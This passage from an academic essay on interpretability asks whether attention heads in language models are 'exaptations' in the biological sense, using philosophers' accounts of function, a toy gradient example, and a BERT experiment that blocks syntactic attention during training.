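Once we fix the period, not every adaptation is an exaptation. For example, the entity-tracking heads in Llama had the same role at the start and end of fine-tuning on arithmetic, although they must once have been random weights. People could still choose a period to get the answer they want, so a claim of exaptation should name both checkpoints it compares. The start of fine-tuning is an obvious choice for the first. Pretraining usually has no such boundary, which is one reason it is hard to say whether function-vector heads are exaptations of induction heads.

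### Functions fixed by recent maintenance

Some philosophers think the most recent period of selection matters most. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, ask why the first selection pressure on a trait should have special status. If we want to know why there are so many feathers, flight is as relevant as warmth. They also cite Darwin's suggestion that angry primates first bared their teeth to prepare for an attack. Humans seldom fight with their teeth, but they still bare them because doing so came to signal anger. In their view, a trait is an adaptation for every purpose that helps explain why it still exists.

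On Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern-history account, which Schwartz (1999) sets out in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, a trait's function is roughly whatever effect natural selection has recently favoured it for. Such selection usually maintains a trait rather than building it. One reason for this view is that a trait's first role is often unknown and may be irrelevant today. Bones, for example, may have started as a store of phosphate. Another is that biologists don't assign a function to a vestigial organ just because it was once useful.

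Suppose the number head formed in pretraining because it helped the model choose verbs. During fine-tuning, updates for other purposes sometimes disturb the head's weights. The model then gets worse at marking essays, so the gradient restores the weights. In that case, marking essays explains why the head is still there, and on the modern-history view, marking essays is the head's function.

However, a head can also survive because fine-tuning doesn't change it. Godfrey-Smith admits that if traits persist mainly through "inertia", many claims about modern-history functions will be false. Inertia is common in fine-tuning. LoRA, for example, leaves every head's original weights unchanged, whether or not the head is useful.

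An idle head can last a long time even when all the weights are free to change. Engineers often add weight decay, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient keeps 99 per cent of its size after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. With η = 0.0003, it would keep only about 5 per cent (e⁻³) after 100,000 steps of pretraining. These settings are invented but not unusual. So survival through a long pretraining run is some evidence that a head was useful, but survival through a short fine-tuning run is hardly any.

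Paul Griffiths takes this into account by requiring the "recent" period to be long enough for a trait to degenerate if it contributed nothing. By this standard, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may be too short, in which case the relevant period would extend back into pretraining, when the head served verbs.

Schwartz also objects that selection may keep a trait for an effect other than the one we have in mind. Biologists studied the mouse gene *Syk* because it seemed crucial for immune cells. When they removed it, most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels needed the gene. Selection may therefore maintain it for its role in blood vessels. Fine-tuning could likewise preserve the number head because the model writes comments on the essays, and those comments need correct verbs too.

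Schwartz's alternative requires that selection built, modified or maintained the trait for an effect at some point, perhaps long ago, and that this effect recently contributed to survival and reproduction. The table applies the three accounts to a number head that formed for verbs and now also helps to mark essays.

| Account | If fine-tuning froze the head | If fine-tuning actively kept the head for marking |
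|---|---|---|
| Gould and Vrba | Adaptation for verbs, exaptation for marking | Adaptation for verbs, exaptation for marking |
| Godfrey-Smith, if only fine-tuning is recent | No function | Marking |
| Schwartz | Verbs, if the head still helps with them | Marking, and verbs if the head still helps with them |

On the modern-history view, a component's present role R supports a conclusion about why the component is still there, not about how it arose. That conclusion still requires evidence that the component would have deteriorated if it had stopped doing R.

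### Two tasks and one weight

Perhaps researchers could find a mechanism's origin in the updates that built it. If the loss is the sum of the losses on several tasks, each gradient step is a sum too, and the total contribution of task T to a weight w is

Δw_T = −η Σ ∂L_T/∂w

where the sum runs over all the steps, and each gradient is calculated with the weights the model had at that step.

In a hypothetical example, a single weight w controls how strongly the number head's output affects the rest of the model. The weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the head is useful for verbs and for pronouns. The example has two versions.

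In the first version, both tasks increase the weight w from the start. The loss on verbs is 2(1 − w)² and the loss on pronouns is ½(1 − w)². At w = 0 their gradients are −4 and −1, so in the first step verbs add 0.4 to the weight and pronouns add 0.1. The next step adds 0.2 and 0.05, which brings w to 0.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to 1. In the end, verbs have contributed 0.8 and pronouns 0.2.

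In the second version, **verbs help only later**. The loss on pronouns falls with a slope of 1 until w reaches 0.2, then stays flat. The loss on verbs is flat until w reaches 0.2, perhaps because a later component doesn't respond to a weaker signal, and then falls with a slope of 2 until w reaches 1. Pronouns therefore add 0.1 to w in each of the first two steps, and verbs add 0.2 in each of the next four. The contributions are again 0.8 from verbs and 0.2 from pronouns.

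| | Both help from the start | Verbs help only later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change due to verbs | 80% | 80% |
| Share due to pronouns | 20% | 20% |
| Final weight with both tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Final weight without pronouns | 1 | 0 |
| Final weight without verbs | 1 | 0.2 |

The shares are the same in both versions, but leaving out a task has different results. In the first version, either task is enough by itself, though pronouns alone would take 44 steps instead of 7 to bring the weight to 0.99. In the second, the weight never moves without pronouns, even though they account for only a fifth of the change. The head in the second version began with pronouns, and verbs then enlarged it, as flight may have enlarged feathers. Anyone who went by the larger share would wrongly conclude that the head formed for verbs.

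Gradient shares can therefore help with the first part of the missing premise, by showing that a task was changing a weight while the component formed. They can't establish the second part, because they describe only the path that training took with both tasks present. In a real network, each task's gradient also depends on weights that the other tasks have changed. Many optimisers also rescale each update by the recent size of the combined gradient, which makes the tasks' contributions harder to separate. The data-attribution study of induction heads used a more sophisticated estimate, but checking it still required retraining models.

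### Four tests of origin

The following tests are in rough order of strength, with the weakest first.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the order of appearance across checkpoints | That a component formed for R, if it appeared before R could lower the loss | That an earlier and a later mechanism developed independently |
| Remove the training signal for R | That the component needs R to form, if it forms anyway | That R helped to form it in ordinary training |
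| Block the supposed ancestor | That the later mechanism needs the ancestor, if it develops anyway | That it developed from the ancestor in ordinary training |
| Fix the origin by design | That the component first formed for R, if R was absent from the data | That later training replaced the mechanism with a new one in the same place |

The order in which a mechanism and its role appear is easy to misread. A role can begin to affect the loss before the model performs it well enough for a test to detect, so a role that seems to appear later may only have gone undetected earlier. The interval between checkpoints also limits how precisely researchers can date either one.

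Removing a training signal, as HAPAX did for copying, comes closer to establishing the missing premise because it shows what happens without R. But removing one signal may not be enough, as the example with two tasks shows. If either task alone would have produced the head, removing them one at a time has no lasting effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Another run without both tasks is needed to catch this error.

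If a component fails to form after researchers remove a signal, the cause may be something else that the removal changed. Blocking an ancestor mechanism has the same problem, but it tests the more specific claim that one mechanism depends on another, which removing a signal usually does not settle.

### Blocking syntactic attention during training

Chen and colleagues blocked a possible precursor of a later mechanism in BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads from a finished model did more damage than removing others, which suggested that BERT needs them for grammar.

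Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by finding the best head for each grammatical relation and calculating how often its strongest attention linked the right two words. As in the bracket experiments, they tested grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would be right half the time.

Across 25 finished BERT models trained from different random starting points, the amount of syntactic attention had no significant correlation with grammatical accuracy. Saphra suggests that the differences between these models may have been too small to have an effect.

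The checkpoints were more encouraging. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, as the loss began to fall steeply, and grammatical accuracy started to improve soon afterwards. To find out whether the accuracy depended on the attention, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention any head gives from one word to the other, summed over both directions. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs.

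| Syntactic attention | Grammar at 100,000 steps (%) | Grammar at 300,000 steps (%) | Prediction loss at 100,000 steps | Prediction loss at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 74 | 75 | 1.77 | 1.55 |
| Rewarded | 74 | 77 | 2.39 | 2.17 |
| Penalised throughout | 67 | 62 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 75 | 76 | 1.75 | 1.55 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented its abrupt rise and reduced grammatical accuracy. Rewarding it made both the attention and the grammatical ability appear earlier. These joint changes are better evidence of a connection than the order in which the two appear in ordinary training.

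The rewarded models predicted hidden words worst of all but did as well on grammar as the ordinary models, so the penalised models' poor grammar isn't just a result of interfering with training or raising the loss.

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop is somewhat too strong. After 300,000 steps, the penalised models still had about half of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The differences of 7 and 13 percentage points are also each slightly less than two standard errors, though Chen and colleagues report the earlier one as statistically significant.

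The penalty may have affected more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the penalised models attended less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. One could test this by penalising attention between nearby words that have no direct grammatical link. If that harmed grammar as much, local context would be the important factor.

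Blocking a mechanism also lets others develop. In the penalised models, the loss began to fall quickly at around 6,000 steps, well before the ordinary models acquired syntactic attention. These models seem to have relied more on distant words. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the models were slightly better at 100,000 steps, though this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. When they kept the penalty on for much longer before lifting it, syntactic attention never rose abruptly. The models were worst when the researchers lifted the penalty while the other strategy was developing.

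So a single blocking experiment can mislead. If a later ability fails to develop, it may have needed the blocked mechanism, or a competing mechanism may have taken over the parts of the network that the ability would have used. Blocking the mechanism for several different durations, as Chen and colleagues did, helps to show how much the result depends on timing.

The experiment is evidence that performance on the grammar test depends on syntactic attention, but not that anything was exapted. Syntactic attention probably formed because linked words help to predict hidden ones, and choosing "themselves" over "himself" relies on the same kind of link. The grammar test was never part of training. The simplest description is that the attention heads kept their role and the rest of the model learned to use them better.

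### Fixing the origin by design

Choosing what a model learns first, as in the experiments with brackets and letter counting, is the strongest of the four tests for a mechanism's original role, and it doesn't require estimating each role's share of the gradient. But later training on text might overwrite the early mechanism. The design also doesn't show that a model trained only on text would develop its grammar heads from anything like bracket heads.

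Combining this design with blocking would help show whether anything useful survives. Researchers could train a model on brackets, reset only the heads that track them, and then train the model on text. They would compare it with a model in which they had reset other heads from the same layers. If the first model learned grammar more slowly, the bracket heads must have contributed something that the others didn't.
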